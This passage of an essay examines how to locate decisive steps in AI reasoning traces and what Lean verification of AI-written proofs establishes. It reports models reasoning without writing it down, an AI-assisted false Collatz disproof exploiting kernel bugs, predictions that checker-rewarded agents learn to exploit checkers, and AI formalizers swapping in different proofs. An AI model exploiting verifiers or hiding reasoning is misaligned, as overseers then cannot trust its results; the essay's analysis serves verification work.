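Resampling would hardly be worth doing if a careful reader could find the decisive step in the text. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI judges can do this. They resampled small Qwen3 models 50 times at every step and called a step consequential if it changed the chance of reaching the trace's own final answer by more than 10 percentage points. For the model they studied most closely, only about 2% of steps qualified.

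In one geometry trace, two sentences that sound almost the same raise the possibility of a mistake. The first is about the problem setup, and nothing changes. The second is about the coordinates of point A, where the model finds a sign error, and its chance of reaching the final answer rises from about 52% to 94%.

Even after training for the task, the judges did badly on correct solutions. On new problems from the same sources, they were right about only 8–16% of the steps they were most confident in, while noise in the measurements would have limited a perfect judge to about 72%. The judges did much better on incorrect solutions (55–60%, against a limit of about 62%), perhaps because a blunder is easier to recognise than a good idea. The largest judge had 32 billion parameters, and Du and colleagues did not test people, so a stronger model or an expert might do better.

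The length of a passage is also a poor guide to where the decisive step is. *QED* (2026), a paper about an open-source system that writes proofs for open problems, reports that models spend pages reproving well-known lemmas and then cover the hard part with phrases like "it is straightforward to verify".

Du and colleagues also found that many traces have no turning point. When they switched on the thinking mode of their smallest model, the share of responses whose chance of success was high from the first step onwards rose from 24% to 61%. Larger models had a similar but smaller effect. Most of the improvement came from problems the model was now likely to solve from the outset, and little came from responses that recovered partway through. Resampling is therefore most informative on problems that a model can only just solve, and many research problems should be of this kind.

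### Applying the method to research proofs

These experiments used small or medium-sized models on problems with short answers. No published study seems to have resampled a frontier model's proof of an open problem.

The closest work on proofs, *Mask-Proof* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), hides a step instead of cutting the trace. It took proofs from recent research papers, blanked out one key formula in each, and asked 17 models to restore the formula. Another model judged whether the restored formula was equivalent to the original, and agreed with human experts 96.8% of the time. Reasoning models beat standard models by 12–27% on the resulting 292 problems.

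Outsiders could use this test on any AI-written manuscript, since it needs no trace. A formula that good models rarely restore is a reasonable candidate for the hard step. However, the model sees the text on both sides of the gap. In one of the paper's examples, from a competition proof, the line after the gap explains how to group the terms and finish by induction, which reveals much of the missing formula. The method also hides only formulas, so it can't test an idea like "let the degree of the field grow".

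Actually resampling a research trace would require a way to judge whether each continuation ends correctly. Open problems have no answer key, so a proof checker would have to take its place. Each continuation would then have to produce a formal proof, and a run that had the right idea but failed to formalize it would count as a failure. An AI grader that reads ordinary proofs would avoid this problem, but its mistakes would add noise to the success-rate curve.

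The success rate from scratch may also be tiny. Suppose a model has a 0.01% chance of solving a problem, and one idea raises this to 1%. That is a hundredfold improvement, the same as going from 1% to certainty, and each counts as about 6.6 bits in Gowers's measure. But 128 continuations would almost certainly show no successes before the idea, and more than a quarter of the time would show none after it either. The curve would look flat at the most important point and jump at a later step that turned a small chance into a large one.

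This objection doesn't apply to every research result. OpenAI's model reportedly solves the unit-distance problem about half the time at its largest budget, so a potential curve for that problem could start near 50%, which is ideal.

Such a curve would still be expensive. OpenAI estimates three hours per run for its average October result. At that rate, a curve with 50 cuts and 128 continuations per cut would take up to 19,200 hours of model time. Later cuts leave less of the run to complete, so the formula in Bachmann and colleagues halves this to about 9,600 hours, or 3,200 times the original run. At $200 per run, roughly the average for OpenAI's August solutions, one curve would cost about $640,000. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) calls a thorough analysis of this sort potentially "cost-prohibitive" for very large models or very long traces, even for simple behaviours.

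*Diverse Alternative Reasoning Traces for Hard Math Problems* describes a method that saves compute by branching from a failed trace only at the steps where the model was uncertain. For the same number of completed traces, it solves 37% more problems than ordinary sampling. If changing one step turns a failure into a success, that step is worth examining closely.

Someone who already suspects a passage needs to cut the trace only twice, just before the passage and just after it. The "Suppose optimistically that" paragraph is an obvious candidate in the unit-distance trace. OpenAI could test whether the model's chances of success changed there with 256 continuations instead of 6,400, which would be enough to show a change of 20 percentage points clearly.

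Only OpenAI could run this experiment, because it requires the unreleased model and the raw trace. Outsiders can give successive portions of the rewritten trace to a public model and see when it starts to succeed. This would show which part of the text helps a reader most, but the original model may have struggled with something else. Even OpenAI would have trouble running the original experiment on results that came from thousands of agents working in parallel, because there is no single trace to cut.

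### Reasoning that does not appear in the text

A model can do some of its work without writing it down. Resampling usually still detects this work, because a model that continues from a truncated transcript recomputes its internal state from the text so far. If it had silently worked something out by that point, it will usually do so again, and the success rate will reflect that. But the success rate may then jump at a sentence that looks unimportant, and a person who reads the passage will not find the idea in it.

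Boppana and colleagues measured how often a model settles on an answer before its text gives any sign of it. They trained probes, small classifiers that predict the final answer from the model's internal activations, and compared them with a second model that read only the text. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions that mostly need recall, the probes could often predict the answer almost from the start, long before the second model could. On the harder science questions of GPQA-Diamond, the probes and the second model improved at nearly the same rate when predicting DeepSeek-R1's answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the rates still differed on GPQA-Diamond, but by less than on MMLU.

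Backtracking and apparent realisations occurred almost exclusively in responses where the probes showed a large shift in the model's beliefs. But the results were inconsistent on whether the shift happened at the same point as the words. These passages are therefore a good sign that something changed during the trace, but a less reliable sign of where it changed.

The text tracks the computation better on hard questions, which is reassuring for research problems, but what counts as hard depends on the model and is changing quickly. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that GPT-6 Astra, with no written working, solved math problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The earlier models in the tests had managed only problems of about 6 minutes. A lemma as hard as the 40-minute problems could now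 appear in a trace with no record of how the model got it.

The decisive step may also be in the prompt. Du and colleagues gave a small model 100 moral dilemmas, with and without a line suggesting the answer. At least one consequential step appeared in 58% of the responses without the suggestion, but in only 15% of those with it. When the suggestion was present, the rest of the reasoning had little measurable effect on the model's answer. Similarly, a research transcript may read like a discovery when someone has told the model which approach to use, so anyone looking for the decisive step should also rerun the problem with parts of the prompt removed.

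Comparing two models can help show whether the text of a trace contains an idea. If potential jumps at the same passage for both the original model and a different model reading the same text, the passage probably contains the idea in a form that other models can use. If only the original model's potential jumps, either the other model is too weak to use the idea or the important part was never written down. Trying several models of different strengths would help separate these explanations.

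## What a proof checked in Lean establishes

When Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from a known list of axioms, as long as the checking program has no relevant bug. This holds even if nobody understands the proof or has found its decisive step. But people use "checked in Lean" for anything from code that nobody outside a laboratory has run to proofs that several independent programs have rechecked.

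Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, set out four questions on his blog, Xena, in November 2026. He thinks people should ask them before relying on Lean code, particularly if an AI system wrote it:

1. Does the formal statement match the written one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does the proof depend on a bug in the kernel?

Checking that the statements match takes a person who can read both. The other three questions are about the code, and computers do most of the checking.

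### From statement to kernel

The earlier theorem about squares of odd numbers makes a short example. With Mathlib loaded, it can look like this:

```
theorem odd_square (n : ℕ) (h : ∃ k, n = 2 * k + 1) :
    ∃ m, n * n = 2 * m + 1 := by
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := h
  exact ⟨2 * k * k + 2 * k, by rw [hk]; ring⟩
```

Everything before `:=` is the statement that if n = 2k + 1 for some k, then n² = 2m + 1 for some m. The rest is a set of instructions for building a proof.

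Lean runs the instructions and produces a proof term, a fully explicit version of the argument. In Lean's type theory every statement is a type, and a proof of it is an object of that type, much as 7 is an object of the type ℕ of natural numbers. The proof term here is a function that takes numbers n and k and a proof that n = 2k + 1, and returns the number m = 2k² + 2k and a proof that n² = 2m + 1.

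The kernel checks that the term has the type the statement requires. Suppose the author had chosen m = 2k² + k by mistake. The term would then need a proof that (2k + 1)² = 2(2k² + k) + 1, which is false for k = 1, where the left side is 9 and the right side is 7. No valid term with this m exists, and the kernel should reject an invalid one.

The instruction `ring` does the algebra. It is a fairly complicated program and may have bugs, but it only produces part of the proof term, which the kernel checks like the rest. The kernel also checks the proof when a language model writes the whole file, so you only have to trust the kernel and the axioms.

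Mathlib relies on three standard axioms:

- `propext` says that two statements are equal if each implies the other.
- `Quot.sound` says that when you sort objects into classes, related objects give the same class.
- `Classical.choice` lets you pick an element from any type that has at least one.

Authors write `sorry` where they haven't proved something yet. If you replace the last two lines of the example with `sorry`, the file still compiles, with a warning. Internally, `sorry` is an extra axiom that supplies a proof of anything, so it appears in the list of axioms a theorem uses. The command `#print axioms odd_square` prints that list for the example.

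Buzzard's last three questions lead to a handful of tests:

| Test | What it involves | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Full compile | Rebuild every file from source | Steps that fail, missing files |
| Axiom audit | List the axioms behind the final theorem | `sorry` and added assumptions |
| Kernel replay | Run the finished proof terms through the kernel again, in a separate process | Skipped or falsified kernel checks |
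| Comparator | Build in a sandbox, replay, and compare with a trusted statement | Code that changes what the theorem says |
| Independent kernels | Repeat the check with separately written programs | A bug that only one kernel has |

### Compiling Fermat's Last Theorem

Getting a proof to compile is usually the easy part, but it was not for Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive integers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any n above 2. In August 2026, Anthropic's Claude produced the first complete formal proof of it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that dozens of agents worked for 11 days, used about six billion output tokens and wrote 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times the size of Mathlib. The agents followed a simplified version of Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof.

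The agents used a platform that checked each theorem separately and assumed that the theorems it cited were true. Even after every theorem had passed, two of them might have relied on each other, or a citation might not have matched the theorem it named. When the last piece was proved, one agent told the team that the accurate description was still "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check", according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*. The next morning the team recompiled all 29,511 theorems from source, and a day later they built them as a single project, with the build set to fail if the final theorem used `sorry` or any axiom beyond the standard three.

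Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at the code. He put it in a sandbox, a closed-off environment, because Lean code can run other programs while it compiles and could in theory delete his files. His computer soon ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he couldn't make any claims about the proof until he saw it compile. The company gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 GB of memory, and the proof compiled there.

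A clean build takes 5 hours and 52 minutes on a machine of that size, or about 560 core-hours. An eight-core laptop would need roughly three days, even if it had enough memory. Anyone may check the proof, but in practice they need a large server to do it.

Code that compiles today may also stop compiling after an update. When the Fermat project moved from Lean 4.30 to 4.33, 19% of its proof files needed individual repair. On a much smaller scale, Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* applied Buzzard's questions to the site's own 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted all 26, but two of the files no longer compiled under the newest release. A claim that a proof compiles should therefore include the Lean version.

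### Checking what the code proves

A Lean file can compile without proving what it appears to prove. *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, by the pseudonymous Sonny, gives seven tiny files that all compile. One is a valid proof that 2 + 2 = 4, five appear to show that 2 + 2 = 5, and one appears to show that 1 is prime.

Two of the six false files depend on a placeholder or an added axiom, and an axiom audit exposes them. Another file turns off the kernel check, and a replay catches it. The other three use misleading definitions and pass every automated check, including one by a separately written kernel. To catch those, someone has to read the statement and the definitions it uses.

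The list of axioms a theorem uses can change for harmless reasons. Artificial Wasteland has a one-line theorem that uses two of the standard axioms in Lean 4.35.0 and all three in 4.36.0, although nobody edited the file, because the newer version's library has a different proof of a basic fact. An auditor should check for axioms beyond the standard three and can ignore which of the three appear.

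Running the audit inside the author's own file has a more serious problem. Lean files can contain metaprograms, code that runs during compilation and builds or alters other Lean code, and a metaprogram can interfere with what Lean displays. Ordinary bugs can also make the display misleading. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a nonsensical proof of the theorem that received the blue check marks Lean's editor shows beside accepted theorems. The proof exploited a bug, present in every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1, in a function outside the kernel that cuts up strings of text.

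*Validating a Lean Proof*, in The Lean Language Reference, says the check marks are enough for everyday work. But it puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberately deceptive ones, and recommends a tool called comparator for both. Although most AI-generated proofs are presumably honest attempts, caution is needed because developers may train a model by rewarding it whenever a checker accepts its proof. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* predicts that agents trained this way will learn to exploit the checker's weaknesses.

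To use comparator, someone first writes the theorem, without its proof, in a trusted file. For the odd-square theorem, this would be the first two lines with `sorry` in place of the instructions. Comparator builds the submitted code in a sandbox and exports the proof terms as data. According to the Lean Language Reference, comparator then loads this data outside the sandbox, where the submitted code can't interfere, and replays it through the kernel. It also checks that the theorem matches the trusted file. The result is only meaningful if the trusted statement is right and the sandbox is secure.

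The Fermat proof passed this test against a file that imports only Mathlib. The theorem's statement involves nothing more advanced than whole numbers and powers, so an odd definition in the 13 million lines can't change its meaning. This matters because many intermediate results are weaker than their names suggest. For example, the code proves Ribet's theorem only in the special case used in the Fermat proof, and according to the project's documentation, such results should not be cited as formalizations of the general theorems.

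### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

Comparator is only as reliable as the kernel it uses, and in July 2026 Lean's kernel turned out to have a serious bug. On July 25, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it's even, or triple it and add one when it's odd, you always reach 1. Kumar's proof contained no `sorry`. Lean accepted it, and so did a recent version of nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust.

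Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False, a statement that should have no proof and that implies every other statement. Lean's developers produced a fix within an hour of the report, according to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026).

The bug affected nested inductive types. You define an inductive type by giving rules for building its members, and it is nested if a member can contain, say, a list of other members, as in a family tree where each person has a list of children. To handle such a definition, the kernel replaces the inner type with an auxiliary type. If the inner type had a parameter that its rules never mentioned, this parameter disappeared in the replacement and the kernel never checked it. A malformed expression in that position could lead to a proof of False.

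Ordinary Lean code couldn't trigger the bug because Lean checks the expression before it reaches the kernel. An attacker needed a metaprogram that sent the definition directly to the kernel. Comparator gave no protection when it used only the official kernel, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026). The bug also affected another kernel, lean4lean, whose code for inductive types is ported from the official kernel.

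Nanoda did check the parameter, but the version that accepted the disproof had an unrelated flaw in how it checked expressions that extract a component from a structure. The disproof put such an expression in the position that the official kernel skipped. Nanoda had received a fix for the flaw about a week before the Lean report. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but can't rule out that the model had seen the nanoda bug report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the Lean fix, suggests that both bugs were discovered then because models had become strong enough to find them.

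An honest mathematician would be very unlikely to hit both bugs by accident, so the episode gives little reason to doubt ordinary human-written proofs. It gives a much stronger reason to recheck AI-generated proofs carefully with up-to-date tools.

A week before, Patrick Hulin had found another bug that made the kernel accept any theorem, with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) notes that comparator blocked that one. After the Collatz episode, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used a cybersecurity AI system to look for more kernel bugs and found several. The developers fixed them all and added the Collatz exploit to the Lean Kernel Arena, a public test suite for Lean kernels.

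### Are extra kernels worth having?

Lawrence Paulson, who created the rival proof assistant Isabelle, doubts the value of storing proofs so that a second checker can verify them. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) compares stored proof terms to a spare car towed everywhere in case the first breaks down. When Lean failed, this backup failed too. Isabelle follows an older design in which only a small protected part of the program can create theorems, so it doesn't need to store proofs for a second checker. Paulson also argues that systems with stored proofs put too much in the kernel, which gives bugs more places to occur. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel missed.

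That was on July 30. Two days later, de Moura reported that nanoda caught all the further mistakes found by Selsam's search. These were bugs that a friendly team had looked for, not a false theorem that anyone believed, so they don't fully answer Paulson. But they show that two kernels can have different weaknesses, and the up-to-date version of nanoda would also have rejected the Collatz disproof.

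The Lean developers have since added more kernels. In October, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) introduced `lake check`, a command that exports a project and rechecks it in a sandbox. Its paranoid mode runs four additional kernels and a version of the official kernel that stops if its memory becomes corrupted. Comparator is still the tool for comparing a theorem with a trusted statement.

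One of the new kernels, con-leche, comes with a formal proof of its consistency, which Claude wrote under Breitner's supervision. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. This rules out programming mistakes like the Collatz bug, but not mistakes in the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, which has a different compiler. He then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust code in Lean, to prove that the translation follows the same checking algorithm. Someone who runs both versions would be misled only if both compilers failed in compatible ways.

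This is somewhat circular, because the official kernel checked con-leche's consistency proof. The proof also assumes that the underlying set theory is consistent. Neither seems a good reason to reject the result, but they mean that extra kernels reduce the trust required without removing it.

Size is a more practical limit. De Moura writes that the current method for external kernels doesn't scale to the largest projects, one of which has more than 50 million lines. Nanoda accepted every declaration in the Fermat proof, but Anthropic first had to modify nanoda to run faster. The company published the changes and says they don't change nanoda's checking rules.

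### Reliability and authority

Thomas Hales led the project that formalized his proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, which took about 20 work-years. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) values mathematics above all for its consistency and reliability, and formal proof takes these qualities furthest because a computer checks every step down to the foundations.

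Some mathematicians worry that Lean's foundations are unfamiliar, because they learned set theory and Lean uses type theory. Hales points to a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner, which shows that ordinary set theory can be encoded in a type theory closely related to Lean's. A version of that type theory can also be encoded in set theory, if we assume that certain very large infinite sets exist. A contradiction in the type theory would then be a contradiction in this slightly stronger set theory. This supports Lean's logic but not any particular program that implements it, and the Collatz bug was a mistake in such a program.

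Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral fellow at the Université du Québec à Montréal, writes in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that he believes results verified in Lean, but that doing so is "basically an appeal to authority". He doesn't consider himself to know that a result is true until he has studied it and convinced himself.

Friedman draws on the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes, who describes deduction as a dialogue between a prover and a skeptic who concedes only when forced to. Lean automates the skeptic's job, but a human skeptic also learns something by doubting. Someone who tries to picture a straight line crossing a circle at three points will fail, and will see from the attempt why it can't be done. A reader who has only Lean's certificate learns that the proof is valid without having this experience.

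I would not treat Friedman's point as an objection to Lean's reliability, because it would still apply to a perfect kernel.

Relying on journals is an appeal to authority too, and referees can take a long time to find a mistake. Wiles first presented his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993. After two months of intensive checking, a reviewer's question exposed a critical gap, which took about a year to repair. Unlike a referee's judgement, a Lean check is repeatable, and other people can use different software to repeat it.

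Hales has the stronger case on whether a theorem is true, provided someone has run the tests. Friedman is right that readers learn less from a certificate than from working through a proof. That matters a great deal to readers who want to adapt the argument to a new problem, but little to those who only want to cite the theorem.

### Tests still missing for the October release

Many of OpenAI's October results had not gone through the full set of tests when Buzzard wrote about them on November 12. He stresses that nothing prevents people from running them and that he has no reason to expect failures. The three papers that OpenAI withdrew over a sign error had no Lean code, so they don't count against the formalized ones. A month earlier, Leech and colleagues had noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the written ones.

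OpenAI seems to have prepared for outside checks. The Lean file that Buzzard links to for the paper on Lech's conjecture is in a folder named "ComparatorChallenges", which suggests that OpenAI wrote trusted statements for comparator. OpenAI may well have run comparator itself, but an independent run would be better evidence.

Since mid-October, `lake check --paranoid` has made it much easier to recheck a project with several kernels. There seems to have been no systematic audit of the October release since then. For the December papers on the four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, GeekRadar mentions a separate public build report, according to which Lean accepted the central theorem. The report is useful initial evidence that the code compiles, but only for that theorem.

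## Whether the formal proof matches the written one

Lean checks a formal theorem, but most readers want to know about the theorem in the paper. The formal version has statement fidelity if it has the same objects, assumptions and conclusion as the written theorem, including any exact numbers. It has argument fidelity if its proof also follows the written proof's route. Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026) define both terms in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*. They explain that you need statement fidelity to know whether a result is true, and both kinds to know whether the derivation you wrote is right.

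A proof can compile when either kind of fidelity fails, because Lean doesn't check it against the paper. Even the short theorem about odd squares in the previous section may not match its written version, because the Lean statement covers only natural numbers and "odd number" could include −3.

### Misstated theorems

Buzzard's first question is whether the formal statement matches the written one. His Xena post illustrates it with a botched version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which amounts to this:

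```
def FermatsLastTheorem : Prop :=
  ∀ x y z n : ℕ, n > 2 → x^n + y^n ≠ z^n
```

The statement looks right, but Lean's natural numbers start at 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so it is false. Lean still compiles it, because you can define a statement without proving it, but no proof of it would compile.

Mistakes that make a formal statement too easy are more dangerous than mistakes that make it false, because a false statement should fail when someone tries to prove it. *Lean Atlas* (Yanahama and Sannai, 2026) gives the example of formalizing "3/2 = 1.5". If an AI system doesn't specify the type of number, Lean assumes natural numbers, whose division rounds down, and the result can be the statement 3/2 = 1, which is true in Lean's arithmetic and easy to prove. Other common failures include missing assumptions and quantifiers in the wrong order. The paper also cites a 2022 analysis of 150 failed translations,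 in which wrong definitions were the most common problem.

Some mismatches in OpenAI's October release are much cruder. In the roughly 38 cases where the Lean code doesn't prove a paper's main theorem, the code doesn't state the theorem either. Buzzard stresses that OpenAI never claimed it did, and suspects that the company published while some formalizations were unfinished. For Lech's conjecture, the subject of paper 194, the code goes only as far as Corollary 5.4, which Buzzard calls "already an impressive achievement". Anyone who can read Lean can spot this kind of mismatch by opening both files, but knowing only that a paper comes with Lean code isn't enough.

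### Statements that take thousands of lines

Fermat's Last Theorem can be stated in one line because Mathlib already has whole numbers and powers. Other statements need concepts that Mathlib lacks. One example is the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry. The formal statement proposed for Google DeepMind's collection of formal conjectures relies on more than 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib for the statement alone.

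The company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups. According to Buzzard, the file with the statement imports over 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library, and around 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that determine what the theorem means. They include the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptions that fit into none of the list's infinite families. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked these definitions carefully. He writes that the fact that Axiom's code proves the statement is by far the strongest evidence that the statement is correct.

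The completed proof is good evidence that the definitions are right, but it only rules out one kind of error. The theorem says that every finite simple group is on the list. If a definition described the wrong group, the real one would be missing, the statement would be false, and Axiom's system couldn't have proved it. But if a definition were too broad and let in extra groups, the theorem would be easier to prove and the code would still compile. So people still need to read the definitions, especially to check that none are too broad.

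### Using Lean Compass to find what needs reading

Yanahama and Sannai's tool Lean Compass picks out the definitions that can change what a chosen theorem means. It works because everything in a Lean project has a type and a value. A theorem's type is its statement, and its value is its proof. A definition's type is the kind of object it defines, and its value is its content.

Suppose a theorem says that every "good" number is even, and its proof uses forty lemmas. If one of the lemmas has a misleading name or a strange statement, the theorem is still true, because Lean has checked that the lemmas prove it. But the definition of "good" matters a lot, because the theorem is trivial if "good" means "divisible by 4". The same applies to any other definitions that "good" depends on.

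Lean Compass starts from the theorem and follows everything its statement mentions, but ignores its proof. When it reaches a definition, it follows both the type and the value. It also always includes any axioms the project adds. Yanahama and Sannai argue that if everything left after this pruning is right, and so are Mathlib and Lean's standard library, then the theorem says what its authors intended.

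How much this reduces a reviewer's reading depends on the project. In a formalization of Brownian motion, the main theorem depends on 227 of the project's own declarations, but a reviewer has to read only 14 of them. In a project on the prime number theorem, a reviewer can check six of the eight main theorems by reading just the theorem itself, because everything in the statement comes from Mathlib. But in a project on cryptographic signatures, which is mostly definitions built on other definitions, the average reduction is only 27%.

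These figures count declarations. Yanahama and Sannai did not measure reviewers' time, and one difficult definition can take longer to read than fifty easy ones. The tool also can't help much once only definitions remain. In Axiom's project, the 5,600 crucial lines are already only about 2% of the imported code, and someone who understands the sporadic groups still has to read them.

### A correct formal proof of a wrong argument

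A formal proof can state the theorem correctly and still not follow the written argument. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, begin with the theorem that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. They wrote a wrong proof, based on the factorisation p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 this gives −1, but p(0) = 1. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1), and both of its factors are nonnegative for x ≥ −1.

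They then asked ChatGPT, running GPT-6 Astra, to write their argument as a Lean proof that compiles. It found the correct factorisation and returned a valid proof. A user who saw only that the code compiled could easily conclude that the original argument was right.

Their other small example starts from a correct proof. If A is a symmetric matrix of real numbers, the trace of A² (the sum of its diagonal entries) is at least zero. The written proof changes coordinates so that A becomes diagonal, which makes the trace a sum of squared eigenvalues. The Lean proof skips the change of coordinates and shows that the trace is the sum of the squares of all A's entries. Both proofs are correct, but the formal one doesn't check the written proof's change of coordinates.

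Bastounis and colleagues attribute such substitutions to the procedure that AI translators typically follow. The AI system starts with a correct formal statement and a written proof, writes Lean code, and revises it until Lean accepts it. Any valid proof counts as success. If the written proof has a mistake, following it faithfully leads to failure, so the procedure rewards finding a different proof. Even when the written proof is correct, the procedure gives no reward for keeping a step that is hard to formalize.

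Even if the finished Lean proof is translated back into English, someone would still have to check that the translation is accurate and then compare it with the original argument.

### Two changed estimates in the Navier–Stokes proof

The main example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* is OpenAI's September proof about the equations of fluid flow. The documentation for OpenAI's code, *NavierStokesAndEuler*, describes two formal theorems, one for flow in ordinary space and one for periodic flow. Each gives smooth starting conditions and a smooth outside force. Under these, no smooth solution lasts for all time in the periodic case, and no smooth solution with bounded energy does in ordinary space. An internal model found the proof. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalize and verify it, according to the OpenAI announcement quoted by Willison.

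Bastounis and colleagues found two places where the code differs from the paper. The first is Lemma 8.6, which solves an equation Nφ = F for a function φ on a two-dimensional torus, where N is the derivative in a fixed direction. The paper bounds the first m derivatives of φ using the first m + 4 derivatives of F. The closest Lean theorem proves a weaker bound that needs m + 5 derivatives of F.

The difference comes from how each proof adds up a Fourier series, which writes F as a sum of waves. Each wave has a frequency k, a pair of whole numbers, and the proofs need to bound its contribution:

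1. If F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, its wave at frequency k has size at most about |k|^−(m+4).
2. Solving for φ can enlarge that wave by a factor of about |k|.
3. Taking m derivatives of φ multiplies it by another |k|^m.

The product is |k|^−3. In two dimensions the sum over all frequencies converges whenever the exponent is below −2, so m + 4 derivatives are enough. The Lean code instead uses a general result that sums terms of size |k|^−4, which requires an extra derivative. The exponents in the written argument add up correctly, so this mismatch gives no reason to doubt the lemma.

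The second change is larger. Part of the paper proves that a certain flow has only one possible velocity by showing that the difference w between any two solutions is zero. One step bounds an effect of pressure near the edge of a large ball. In the paper, the bound depends on the ball's radius and the size of w inside the ball. The Lean bound also depends on how quickly w varies from place to place, and Bastounis and colleagues say the two bounds are hard to compare.

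The proofs of this step also differ. The paper cites a textbook theorem about operators called Riesz transforms. The Lean proof uses a simpler fact about the same operators, which follows easily from Fourier analysis, but this requires introducing a derivative of w. This approach may have been easier than formalizing the textbook theorem. The Lean result is stronger in one respect, because it holds at every moment in time, while the paper's holds at almost every moment.

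Neither mismatch casts doubt on the formal theorem. Lean accepted the final result, so the estimates its proof uses must be strong enough. Bastounis and colleagues agree that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct, and they do not claim that the written proof is wrong. Reed (2026), in *Anders Hansen spots m+4 to m+5 shift*, quotes Hansen as saying that both proofs may well be valid. The full headline's description of the mismatch as a "Proof Error" is therefore misleading. OpenAI does not appear to have replied publicly.

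The mismatches matter more to someone who wants to reuse part of the paper. A mathematician who needs the four-derivative bound elsewhere can't cite the Lean code for it. Referees also still have to check the written argument, even though a formal proof exists. Fabian Circelli told Reed that formalization "is trying to replace peer review". In its documentation, OpenAI promises only formalizations of "the results presented in" its papers. The mismatches are consistent with that promise if "results" means the main theorems, but Lemma 8.6 is a counterexample if it includes every numbered lemma.

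*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* warns in its abstract that this kind of formalization may offer "no confidence" in the written argument. I think that is too strong for this case. Two changed estimates in a paper of more than 120 pages don't show how closely the rest corresponds, and someone would need to compare the Lean proof with the paper lemma by lemma to find out. Wherever the Lean proof does follow the paper, it supports the paper's reasoning. Bastounis and colleagues also say that OpenAI's related proof about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, very likely has substantial mistranslations, but they base this on preliminary checks and give no examples.

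The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released in November does not have this problem. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, points out that it exists only as Lean code. There is no written argument to compare it with, so only its formal statement has to match the Riemann hypothesis.

### No algorithm can catch every bad translation

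Bastounis and colleagues also prove a limit on what any automatic translator can do. Suppose a textbook takes a polynomial p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) with whole-number coefficients and defines n* as the smallest natural number n for which p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers x₁, …, xₖ. It then sets r = 1/(n* + 1) and states that, obviously, (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

The algebra is trivial, but the remark only makes sense if n* exists. It does not exist for the polynomial x₁ + x₂ − n, because x₁ = n and x₂ = 0 is a solution for every n.

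Lean code can hide this problem. Mathlib's `sInf` returns the smallest member of a set of natural numbers, or 0 if the set is empty. A translation that uses `sInf` would therefore set n* = 0 and r = 1 without warning, and Lean would accept the identity about a number that the textbook's definition leaves undefined.

The theorem is that if there are at least nine unknowns (k ≥ 9) and a computer can list all polynomials of this type, then no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial on the list, whether n* exists. This includes algorithms that can consult a hypothetical device that solves the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input.

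The proof turns each computer program into a polynomial on the list, whose equation has a solution for a given n exactly when the program stops on input n. So n* exists exactly when the program runs forever on at least one input. The hypothetical device could determine whether the program stops on any single input, but there are infinitely many inputs to check.

The same theorem limits how reliably an algorithm can detect bad translations. A translation of the textbook's remark that uses `sInf` is faithful exactly when n* exists. An algorithm that could always recognise an unfaithful translation could therefore decide whether n* exists, which no algorithm can do. Bastounis and colleagues construct increasingly hard problems, with no upper limit, by adding more layers of "for every" and "there exists" to the definition. They conclude that faithful translation is "harder than any computational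 problem". This informal claim applies to a translator that must always answer, either by giving a faithful translation or by saying that none exists.

The theorem doesn't apply to a translator that may reply "I don't know". The translator could also write "if n* exists, then the identity holds", which is weaker than the textbook's statement but lets the reader see the assumption. Nobody has a general method for deciding whether n* exists, so the theorem doesn't show that people can do what machines can't. An author has the advantage of knowing what they meant, which helps with ambiguous wording but not with a definition that fails for reasons they never noticed.

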